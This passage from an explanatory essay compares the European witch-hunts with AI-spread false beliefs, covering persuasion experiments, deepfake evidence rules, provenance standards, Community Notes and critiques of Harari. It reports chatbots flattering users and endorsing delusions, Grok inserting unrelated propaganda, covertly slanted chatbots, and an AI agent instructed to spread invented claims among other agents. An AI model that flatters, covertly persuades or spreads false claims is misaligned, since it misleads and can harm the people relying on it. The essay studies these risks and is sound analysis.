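
One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see at least one argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to everybody's home page. Even so, 40 per cent never saw an argument, although they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Assuming no effect on those people, the effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so brief asides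 were also weaker than a sustained argument.

A side experiment shows that a hidden slant can shift opinion when people do discuss the subject. Researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or was balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

A company that wanted to change many minds would therefore probably need its chatbot to raise the subject more often, and people might notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics, and users noticed.

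That is reassuring about propaganda, but much less so about the users who came to believe they were prophets or the victims of a plot, because they were already talking to their chatbots. It would be unethical to try to produce such beliefs in volunteers in an eight-week experiment.

### False claims among AI agents

AI systems increasingly read what other AI systems have written. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models, and no human participants, on 540 false claims invented for the study. Each claim was that some named thing belonged to a larger group.

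A typical trial had six AI agents, which could send one another messages, keep private notes and search a small simulated web. Only one agent had instructions to promote the false claim and publish articles supporting it. In each of ten rounds, the other five searched, declared whether they accepted the claim, and published a supporting article if they did.

When asked about the claims on their own, the models accepted between 0 and 9 per cent of them. After ten rounds, the five ordinary agents accepted between 34 and 96 per cent, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant, accepting 35 per cent on average, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the least, accepting 94.5 per cent. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

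The researchers also silenced the promoter halfway through, leaving its articles and the other agents' notes in place. In the two small models they tested, acceptance five rounds later was within a point of where it had been. The promoter's own messages and articles were probably enough to keep acceptance high, without a feedback loop in which agents find articles by other agents who believed the same source. Acceptance also stayed high in a version where the ordinary agents never published anything.

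With no defence, 84.4 per cent of the agents' answers endorsed the false claim. Reminding the agents to think independently reduced this only to 79.7 per cent, and labelling the original web pages as official only to 83.4 per cent. Adding articles that refuted the claim cut it to 57.1 per cent, and sending a correction directly to every agent cut it to 27.8 per cent.

These figures don't directly measure how people would behave, and "accepting" a claim here means only that a model chose that label. The test was also hard, because the researchers had invented the things the claims described. The simulated web had no page contradicting the claims until the researchers added one, so an agent that trusted its search results had no other evidence. Yu and colleagues report a similar case outside the laboratory. In 2026, an investigation found that paid services had filled the Chinese web with articles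 about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants recommended it as a top choice.

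## Rules, labels and review for machine-made claims

In the experiments, people and AI agents accepted claims that looked like evidence and seldom checked them. Courts, legislators, online platforms and AI companies are now trying to change what looks like evidence, or what they will accept as evidence, as early modern courts did when they tightened their rules of proof. Most of the new measures are too recent to have had a measurable effect, but researchers have tested crowd-written notes and warning labels fairly thoroughly.

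### Invented cases and faked recordings

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. Opposing lawyers could not find the decisions. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since listed more than a thousand cases worldwide in which courts dealt with material that AI had made up.

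An invented court decision is easy to catch because courts publish the real ones, but there is no public register of genuine recordings to check a video against. In September 2025 Victoria Kolakowski, a judge in California, threw out a housing lawsuit because the plaintiffs had submitted a fake video of a witness. She noticed that the witness's face was blurry and kept repeating the same expressions, so a better fake might have fooled her.

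*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more serious case in Texas, where a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings and a grand jury indicted someone based on them. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason in the court file, and the fabrication became public only when another judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that a technical examination exposed the recordings as fake.

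Such cases seem to be rare in federal courts. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal judges, and 931 replied (45 per cent). Only 15, or 1.6 per cent, said someone in their court had challenged a photograph or recording as a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake made with AI. But the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged, and it left out state courts. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who says family cases have become a hotbed for fabricated images.

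### Two draft rules for American courts

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what juries in US federal courts may see and hear. The committee that drafts changes to them has spent three years on AI and worked on one rule for evidence acknowledged to be machine-made and another for suspected fakes.

Suppose a technician runs a photograph through facial recognition software and tells the jury that the software matched it to the defendant. If an expert witness gave that opinion, Rule 702 would require the prosecution to show that the expert had properly applied reliable methods to enough data. It is unclear whether Rule 702 covers a technician who only ran the software, and the defence cannot cross-examine software. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests to the software's output.

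The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted Rule 707 in May so that a party offering machine-generated output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests that found few errors. Peter Binsfeld's figure for how rarely witches accused anyone falsely could not have met such a requirement.

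The committee had voted 8–1 to publish an earlier version for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee decided in May 2026 to consult technical specialists before publishing the new version. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules.

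A proposed rule for suspected fakes, Rule 901(c), is still a working draft. At present, a court can admit a recording if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. If a landlord plays a recording of a tenant making threats, a witness who recognises the tenant's voice is usually enough. Under the draft, a tenant who claimed that AI had made the recording would first have to produce evidence of that. The landlord would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The committee's draft note warns that a witness's testimony would not ordinarily be enough at this stage, because a good fake can fool an honest witness.

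Jean Bodin argued that courts should demand less proof of witchcraft because it was so hard to detect, whereas the committee would respond to a similar difficulty by demanding more proof. But the tenant has to find some evidence before the landlord has to do anything, and that may take an expert the tenant can't afford. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's texts, has proposed a list of facts that could count as evidence, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight items concern what a person can see or hear in the recording.

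The committee decided in May that there were too few cases to justify a new rule, but it intends to have the text ready in case that changes. At its meeting on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, who works on policy at OpenAI, said she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. Anderson and a Meta manager who spoke at the meeting both work on ways of labelling AI content, the main alternative to detection, so they have a professional interest in this conclusion, but they also know the technology well.

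### Signed records and where they fail

The alternative is provenance, a verifiable record of where a text, image or recording came from and how it was altered. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that follows the standard. The camera records statements, called assertions, about details such as the time and the device. It also runs the image data through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if even one pixel does. The camera gathers the codes for the statements and the image into a record, called a claim, and signs it with a secret digital key. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the result a claim signature. The camera stores the assertions, claim and signature in the image file. If an editor crops the picture, the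 editing program creates and signs a new record that lists the crop and includes the camera's record as its source.

A reader's software then recalculates the image's code and compares it with the one in the record. It also checks the signature with the signer's public certificate and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If someone has changed the image since the last signature, the codes no longer match.

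The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot is a new file without one and many platforms strip such data from uploads. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* posted an AI-generated video that carried a C2PA record on eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real. A missing record is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is fake. imgkey, an anonymous technical guide, describes a partial remedy, an invisible watermark that links the image to a stored copy of the record. Watermarks survive moderate changes but can fail after heavier ones.

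A valid record can also mislead. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image that another camera had taken, and Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. Even when a camera works perfectly, its signature confirms only what the camera captured. A modern camera would have correctly certified the staged pictures of the Cottingley fairies as unaltered photographs.

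### Europe's duty to mark AI content

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory. Companies that provide AI systems must design them to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video the systems generate. People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial responsibility for it.

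These duties took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). An amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That extension covers most chatbots now in use, so it is too early to know whether the marks make a difference.

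A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It requires signed metadata (information stored in the file), and IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA's technology meets this requirement. Companies generally have to use more than one kind of mark, but ordinary text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. A program can add a watermark by favouring certain words in a pattern that software can later detect. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that text under 200 tokens (about 150 English words) is exempt, and most rumours on social media are shorter than that.

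By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. The law still applies to xAI. A propagandist who runs a downloaded model on a private computer can leave the marks out and is unlikely to fear a European regulator.

Anderson told the American committee that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check content. This may be changing. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, says that Google is working with OpenAI, Apple and others on its SynthID watermark.

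### Notes that people on both sides approve

Marks of this kind can show that a machine made something, but not whether it is true. On X, formerly Twitter, users judge the truth of posts through Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025 after ending its payments to professional fact-checkers there.

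X does not simply publish the notes with the most votes, because a large faction could then approve whatever suited it. Its program looks for notes that people approve even though they usually disagree with each other. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

*r* = *m* + *a* + *h* + *p*·*q*

Here *m* is the average rating, *a* is how generous this rater usually is, *p* is the rater's viewpoint, *q* is the note's slant, and *h* is how helpful the note seems after allowing for the other terms. The program has no data on the raters' politics. It estimates all the values from past ratings by finding those that best predict the ratings. X publishes a note if *h* is at least 0.4.

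Suppose the average rating is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous, so *a* is 0. Of 1,000 raters, 900 have a viewpoint of −1 and 100 have a viewpoint of +1. If all 900 approve a note and all 100 reject it, a slant of −0.5 explains the ratings completely, because 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. That leaves *h* at 0, and the note stays hidden. If 90 per cent of each group approve a different note, slant explains nothing, *h* is 0.4, and X publishes it. Both notes have 90 per cent approval overall. (The real program also pulls its estimates towards zero, so a note with few ratings needs stronger support.)

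X's rule discounts agreement among people who nearly always agree, much as Spee discounted accusations that repeated one rumour. But it fails when both sides share a false belief. Catholics and Protestants in Germany in 1600 disagreed bitterly about religion, but most people on both sides would have approved a note saying that witches cause hailstorms. The rule is better suited to beliefs that divide a society than to mass false beliefs.

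Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied some 40,000 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note, and compared posts that received one with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46 per cent and likes by about 44 per cent. But over a post's whole life, notes reduced reposts by only about 12 per cent. Since a note prevents about 46 per cent of later reposts, this implies that only about a quarter of all reposts (0.12 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.26) would have come after the note.

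Another team, led by Yuwei Chuai, studied what happened when X began showing notes to all its users. They found no detectable fall in overall engagement with misleading posts, and thought the notes probably appeared too late to reduce it.

X published fewer than 10 per cent of the 1.7 million notes written between 2021 and early 2025, according to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group. Some of the rest were surely bad or unnecessary. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against misinformation and which X has sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X was not showing the notes to all users on 209 of the posts, or 74 per cent.

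AI could help shorten the delay. Since July 2025 X has let AI programs propose notes, which people then rate under the same rule. In an earlier experiment, Soham De and colleagues had a language model combine the existing notes on a post into a new one, and participants preferred it to the best existing note about 75 per cent of the time. But raters may approve a note because it sounds well informed, and those with little time may miss an AI's errors, as participants in the persuasion experiments often did.

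### Labels, and real recordings that people call fake

Warning labels on some false posts can make people more willing to share the false posts without one. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this in 2020. People who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8 per cent of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share 16.1 per cent of those and 36.2 per cent of the false headlines without one. They apparently took the missing label as a sign that someone had checked the story.

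Readers are partly right to trust unlabelled posts more. Suppose 40 of 100 posts are false and fact-checkers label 20 of the false ones. Of the 80 posts that remain, 20 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled post is false has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent, but it is a mistake to treat it as close to zero. Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared if they also marked true headlines as true, which is much more work for fact-checkers. Europe's marking rules could have the same side effect, since a fake without a mark may look more genuine when people expect AI pictures to carry one.

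"AI-generated" labels also make people doubt things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Participants assumed that an AI had written the labeled headlines entirely, without human supervision.

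When fakes are common, liars can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris was made with AI. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested such claims on more than 15,000 Americans, using real scandals involving politicians. Politicians who called the story misinformation regained some support among people who had read about the scandal, but the denial made little difference to people who had seen a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may offer less protection now.

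The draft note to Rule 901(c) discusses the same danger in court. Federal judges can already exclude general demonstrations of how easy it is to fake something, and in *United States v. Peterson* an appeals court approved a judge's decision to exclude one about text messages. In a New York case, a judge set aside a verdict for the defence because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Nobody can stop people from making such claims outside a courtroom.

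### What AI companies have changed

Nobody can attach a crowd-written note to a private conversation with a chatbot. Labels don't help much there either, because the users who came to think they were prophets already knew they were talking to an AI. Developers are in a better position to act.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. The company explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It had not tested for sycophancy before the release.

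OpenAI scored the answers of GPT-5, released that August, for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-5 scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy was 69 per cent lower for free users and 75 per cent lower for paying ones. GPT-5.4 also showed a large improvement in the later tests on harmed users' conversations.

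OpenAI made further changes in October 2025, after consulting mental health professionals. In difficult test conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users complained that it gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again within days, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

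A chatbot can also give fewer false answers by saying more often that it doesn't know. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that standard tests discourage this, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better. They compared two OpenAI models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. The older model would score higher on a test that counts only correct answers.

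Kalai and colleagues suggested that tests should state how sure a model must be before it answers, and set the penalty for errors to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. If a model is 60 per cent sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. If it is 90 per cent sure, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

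Users may not welcome the change. A company whose chatbot admits ignorance half the time could lose customers to one whose chatbot guesses.

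## The argument from the witch-hunts to AI

Writers who worry about AI often use the witch-hunts as a warning. The best known is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. He thinks the witch-hunts refute what he calls the naive view of information, because printing helped people spread stories about an imaginary threat. The naive view holds that more information leads to truth, and truth to wisdom and power. On this view, lies and mistakes exist, but a growing supply of information will expose them. *AI futures* (Martin, 2026), a review of the book, quotes Harari's verdict that the hunts were a problem "made worse by more information".

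Harari gave his reasons in an interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. He said that truth takes time and effort to establish and is complicated and often painful, while fiction can be easy to produce, simple and pleasant. A scholar who wants to write a true account of the Roman Empire may spend ten years learning to read inscriptions and must then work out which are propaganda, while a novelist can write whatever comes to mind. Harari expects fiction to win if the two compete freely, so he thinks societies have to fund universities, newspapers and courts to find the truth. He puts most trust in institutions with self-correcting mechanisms, meaning ways to find and fix their own mistakes.

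In *From printing presses to Facebook feeds* (The Conversation, 2025), the philosopher Julie Walsh compares witch-hunting manuals with social media. Demonologists quoted one another until repetition looked like evidence, and today a platform's algorithm shows a post to more people as it gets more reactions. In 1677 the English clergyman and physician John Webster complained that demonologists copied one another's lies. Walsh notes that sceptics like Webster blamed the writers and hardly mentioned the printers and booksellers, who made most of the money. She asks who is responsible when the same thing happens online.

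The witch-hunts show that more information doesn't always bring a society closer to the truth, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. They are a much weaker basis for predicting what AI will do, since they are one case, and these writers chose it because it went badly. Printers also produced anatomy textbooks and astronomical tables, and a writer who started from those would probably make a more optimistic forecast.

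### Brandeis and the critics of the alarm

Harari associates the naive view with the American judge Louis Brandeis. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a woman who had helped found a communist party. In a separate opinion, reproduced by the National Constitution Center, Brandeis argued that "the fitting remedy for evil counsels is good ones" and that the function of speech is to free people from irrational fears, such as the fear of witches.

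Machielsen replied in 2020 that more and better speech did not end belief in witchcraft. He called the belief "free-speech-resistant", citing Thomas Waters's work on modern Britain. Waters's evidence is strong, since Victorian newspapers could mock witchcraft freely and people still attacked supposed witches. The hunts themselves are a weaker test of Brandeis's claim, because Europe had far more information in 1600 than in 1400 but did not have free speech. Sceptics could publish only at some risk. Spee published his attack on the witch courts anonymously, and lawyers who objected to a trial could be accused of protecting witches.

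Brandeis may also have mentioned witches to show that fear of serious harm does not by itself justify suppressing speech. In that comparison, the people who burnt women correspond to officials who punish speakers out of fear. His sentence is wrong about how the fear of witches ended, but as a warning about acting on fear, it fits Bodin and Boguet very well.

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, thinks the alarm about AI is a fear of this kind. In *AI, Misinformation, and Witchcraft*, he calls the elite panic over misinformation "not evidence-based" and mocks a World Economic Forum survey in which 1,490 experts, most of them judging outside their own field, ranked misinformation as the greatest danger. He argues that confident forecasts about AI are premature because nobody really knows how people form beliefs. The 2024 elections mostly supported his view on faked political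 content, but they did not test the effects of long private conversations with chatbots.

Barthold's review of *Nexus* in Reason, *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, adds that Harari assumes trends will continue and countermeasures will never come. Barthold also finds the history careless. Harari links the fall of the Roman Republic to weak information networks, but Julius Caesar rose to power partly because he could get reports of his victories in Gaul back to Rome quickly. The historian Niall Ferguson (2025) is harsher, saying in *The Doom Nexus* that Harari's alarm about AI rests on "shallow scholarship".

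These complaints are a reason to check Harari's claims about the witch-hunts one at a time, but they do not refute them. The argument from the witch-hunts to AI needs roughly these premises:

- Printing helped to cause the hunts, and AI will affect beliefs in a similar way.
- The hunts ended because some body could stop people from acting on the belief, and such a body exists, or could exist, today.
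- New technology spreads false claims faster than anyone can correct them.
- A private conversation with a chatbot affects beliefs much as a printed book does.
- The false beliefs that AI spreads are as hard to check as the belief in witches.

### Whether printing caused the hunts

Judges near Lake Geneva were holding witch-hunts with over a hundred executions around 1430, before Gutenberg had a working press, although Walsh says that hunts were rare before 1500 and became more common after the *Malleus* appeared. Hunting declined after 1520 or 1530, while printers kept producing more books. Data on first trials in 553 cities suggest that new editions of the *Malleus* had some effect, and that the example of nearby cities had a much larger one.

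Machielsen also points out that most hunts began with villagers who did not get along. Printing did not create those quarrels, but it probably helped more judges learn to ask about the sabbath and accomplices, which made a quarrel much more dangerous. Printing therefore contributed to the hunts but was not enough to cause them by itself, since Portugal had printers too.

Wink (2025), in *Information has no essential link to truth*, repeats a comparison from *Nexus* between the *Malleus*, an international bestseller, and Copernicus's 1543 book arguing that the earth goes round the sun, which sold far fewer copies. This shows that sales are no guide to truth. But Copernicus wrote for mathematicians, and his theory was accepted anyway.

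The same presses also printed the sceptics. Weyer, Scot and Spee all published during the hunts, and Bekker's book sold very well. The early sceptics did lose for a long time, but Harari's explanation for why they lost doesn't fit, because demonology was laborious, complicated and frightening. Learned men spent years collecting classical and biblical references for it. Scot's position, that a toothless old woman can't fly, was the simpler one.

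This difference makes AI look more worrying. A scholar used to need years to write a learned defence of a false belief, but a chatbot can now write one in seconds.

Harari himself thinks the comparison with printing understates the danger, because people decided what a press would print, whereas an AI can make its own decisions. Researchers have found that in most of the Claude conversations with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, the user proposed the story and Claude endorsed it. This puts Claude somewhere between a press and an independent decision-maker, since it wrote new confirmations on request but seldom invented the belief.

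### Who could stop the harm

Harari cites science and the US Constitution as examples of self-correction, and thinks the Catholic Church finds it hard to correct its doctrine. The witch-hunts don't fit this pattern well. The Spanish Inquisition corrected itself more thoroughly than any other institution, when its council rewrote the rules and cleared people it had already punished. The Royal Society said almost nothing about witches, and some of its fellows defended the belief in them. Harari could correctly reply that the Inquisition changed its procedure and kept its doctrine, but the change in procedure was enough to stop its witch burnings.

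He also prefers societies in which many separate bodies make decisions, because a single centre may have nobody to catch its mistakes. Yet the worst hunts took place in Germany, where small territories ran their own courts and often nobody could overrule them. In France, a distant central court reduced the number of executions. Central control isn't always safer, because it extends the judgement of the people at the centre, good or bad, to everyone below them. In Ellwangen, the ruler himself was behind the hunt.

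AI companies have a great deal of central control. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o for all users within days. But when customers complained about losing the model itself, the company brought it back. The Inquisition's council in Madrid never faced that kind of pressure from customers.

When a false belief can do harm only through an institution, courts and regulators can still prevent that harm, as courts did in the witch trials. Someone who wants to use a fabricated recording to put a neighbour in prison has to convince a judge. A user who cuts off contact with a sister because a chatbot told them a plot was real needs nobody's permission, and neither did the men who killed suspected witches with machetes in Sukumaland. When a chatbot encourages such harm, the company that runs it is often the only body that could notice in time.

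The history partly supports Barthold's point that people develop countermeasures, but some already existed before the worst hunts. The Carolina restricted torture in 1532, decades earlier, but judges set its safeguards aside when they were frightened enough.

### How much speed matters

The novelist Naomi Alderman (2025), in *Don't Burn Anyone at the Stake Today*, treats digital media as humanity's third information crisis, after writing and printing. She blames printing for centuries of religious bloodshed, though her main examples are burned heretics. She expects the present crisis to last for the rest of her readers' lives.

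That timescale fits the decline of beliefs better than the end of killings, because institutions can stop the harm long before people change their minds. Popular fear of witches in England lasted for generations after the last execution, but the governor of Massachusetts closed the Salem court within months of opening it.

Speed matters most relative to how quickly somebody can step in. In the invented hunt used earlier to explain the feedback loop, each confession led to 1.6 more. Suppose a higher court needs three months to hear about the hunt and stop it. If each round of arrests takes a month, the hunt will go through three rounds in that time, and the last will contain about 4 confessions (1.6³). If each round takes a week, with the same fear and the same court, there will be thirteen rounds, and the last will contain about 450 confessions (1.6¹³).

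Brandeis similarly thought more speech was the right remedy if there was time for discussion to expose the falsehood, and that only an emergency could justify repression. Harari's summary of the opinion leaves out the condition about time.

AI can speed up corrections too. In experiments, a few minutes' conversation with a chatbot can weaken a conspiracy belief that someone has held for years. But the people in those experiments had agreed to take part, and a person who is spreading a rumour seldom asks for a rebuttal. On X, volunteers write accurate notes, but these usually appear after most of the reposting is over.

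### Books and private conversations

A printed book is public, so opponents can answer it. Spee could read Binsfeld's arguments and rebut them, and Webster could compare demonologists' books and see that they copied from each other. Nobody outside the company that runs a chatbot can examine millions of private chats this way. Researchers know what chatbots told the 19 users who reported psychological harm only because those users shared their logs.

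In a 2026 review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Robinson writes that Harari worries an AI could become a person's whole connection to the world. No book could do that, or ask a reader why they believe something and then answer with arguments tailored to them.

However, privacy should also make it harder for a false belief to become a mass false belief. Villagers who feared witches heard the same fear from their neighbours, preacher and magistrate, whereas someone whose chatbot says they are a prophet will probably find that their neighbours disagree. But the users in the logs separately arrived at similar stories about awakened machines, so thousands of people could come to share a belief without discussing it with each other. Whether they would then find one another and persuade others is an open question.

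Barthold doubts that many would. He criticises Harari for reasoning that because some people find QAnon convincing, nearly everyone will find AI-made ideologies convincing. The eight-week experiment supports his doubt, since the covertly slanted chatbot changed political opinions very little. But a chatbot that openly argued against people's views changed those views a lot in one long conversation, and the users most at risk are those who want long conversations. AI is therefore more likely to seriously harm a few people than to convert a whole society, at least if chatbots keep behaving as they do now.

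### Unseen agents and checkable claims

Demonologists argued about whether a witch could turn into a mouse and enter a house through the keyhole. Machielsen reports that the judge Nicolas Rémy thought so and the Jesuit Martin Delrio did not. No observation could have settled the matter. Belief in witches was also part of a larger set of ideas about God, spirits and nature, and some people accepted it along with the rest without ever expecting to meet a witch.

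Unlike accusations of witchcraft, many of the false claims that AI spreads can be checked. Investigators can find out who shelled a monastery, and a court can look up whether a case exists. Checking takes effort, and AI makes false claims easier to produce, but it can also make them easier to check. The witch-hunts are therefore a poor guide to fake news, which is what writers like Walsh mostly use them to explain.

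The witch-hunts are a better guide to beliefs about secret plots and hidden minds. A woman who thinks her sister is plotting against her can take kindness as a trick, and no agreed test can show a user whether a chatbot has feelings. Here the attitude of the French essayist Michel de Montaigne seems more useful than a refutation. Montaigne met some convicted witches in Germany and thought they needed medicine. He did not claim to know that witches were impossible, but he thought a conjecture was a poor reason to burn someone alive.

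### Beliefs that ruin their believers

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) draws a different warning from the history of false beliefs. Like Hofhuis and Boudry, Kulveit treats ideas as competing to be copied. Until now ideas have needed living people to carry them, and Kulveit thinks that ideas, like viruses, spread badly if they kill their hosts too quickly. The Xhosa prophecy ruined the people who believed it, and nobody believes it today. He adds that harmful ideologies that last usually direct the harm at another group. Witch-hunting doesn't fit this well, since villagers mostly accused people from their own communities.

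This limit doesn't apply to a virus that lives mainly in another species, because it can kill humans and still spread. Kulveit argues that ideas could escape the limit in the same way if they spread mainly from one AI to another. In a trivial example from 2024, Google's AI advised putting glue in pizza sauce, repeating an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article. Kulveit thinks successful ideas are more likely to persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them than to destroy their own food, which he doesn't expect AI to do. He argues that votes and money would not protect people whose own preferences had changed, because the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle.

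In experiments with groups of AI agents, false claims invented by researchers spread widely among the agents, which supports one step of this argument. Some users' campaign to keep GPT-4o also resembles what he predicts, though people have always defended products they like.

Kulveit's use of the Xhosa case is weaker. As one reader replied, more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. The movement ended when its last prophesied date passed without the prophecy coming true, not when its believers died out, and two years later some survivors were still talking about miracles. Another objection is that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa carriers, just as ideas spreading among AIs wouldn't need human ones, yet those ideas have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa. A defender of Kulveit can answer that ideas might spread among AIs regardless of their effect on people, which could still be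 dangerous. For now, though, people pay for the computers that AI systems run on, and companies would lose money if their chatbots ruined their customers.

The witch-hunts are also a problem for Kulveit's argument. European courts executed about 45,000 people over three centuries, far too few to threaten the societies that believed in witches. The limit he describes therefore never took effect, and the belief lasted for centuries. Courts stopped the executions by requiring better evidence, which they could do whether an accusation came from a neighbour or a printed book.
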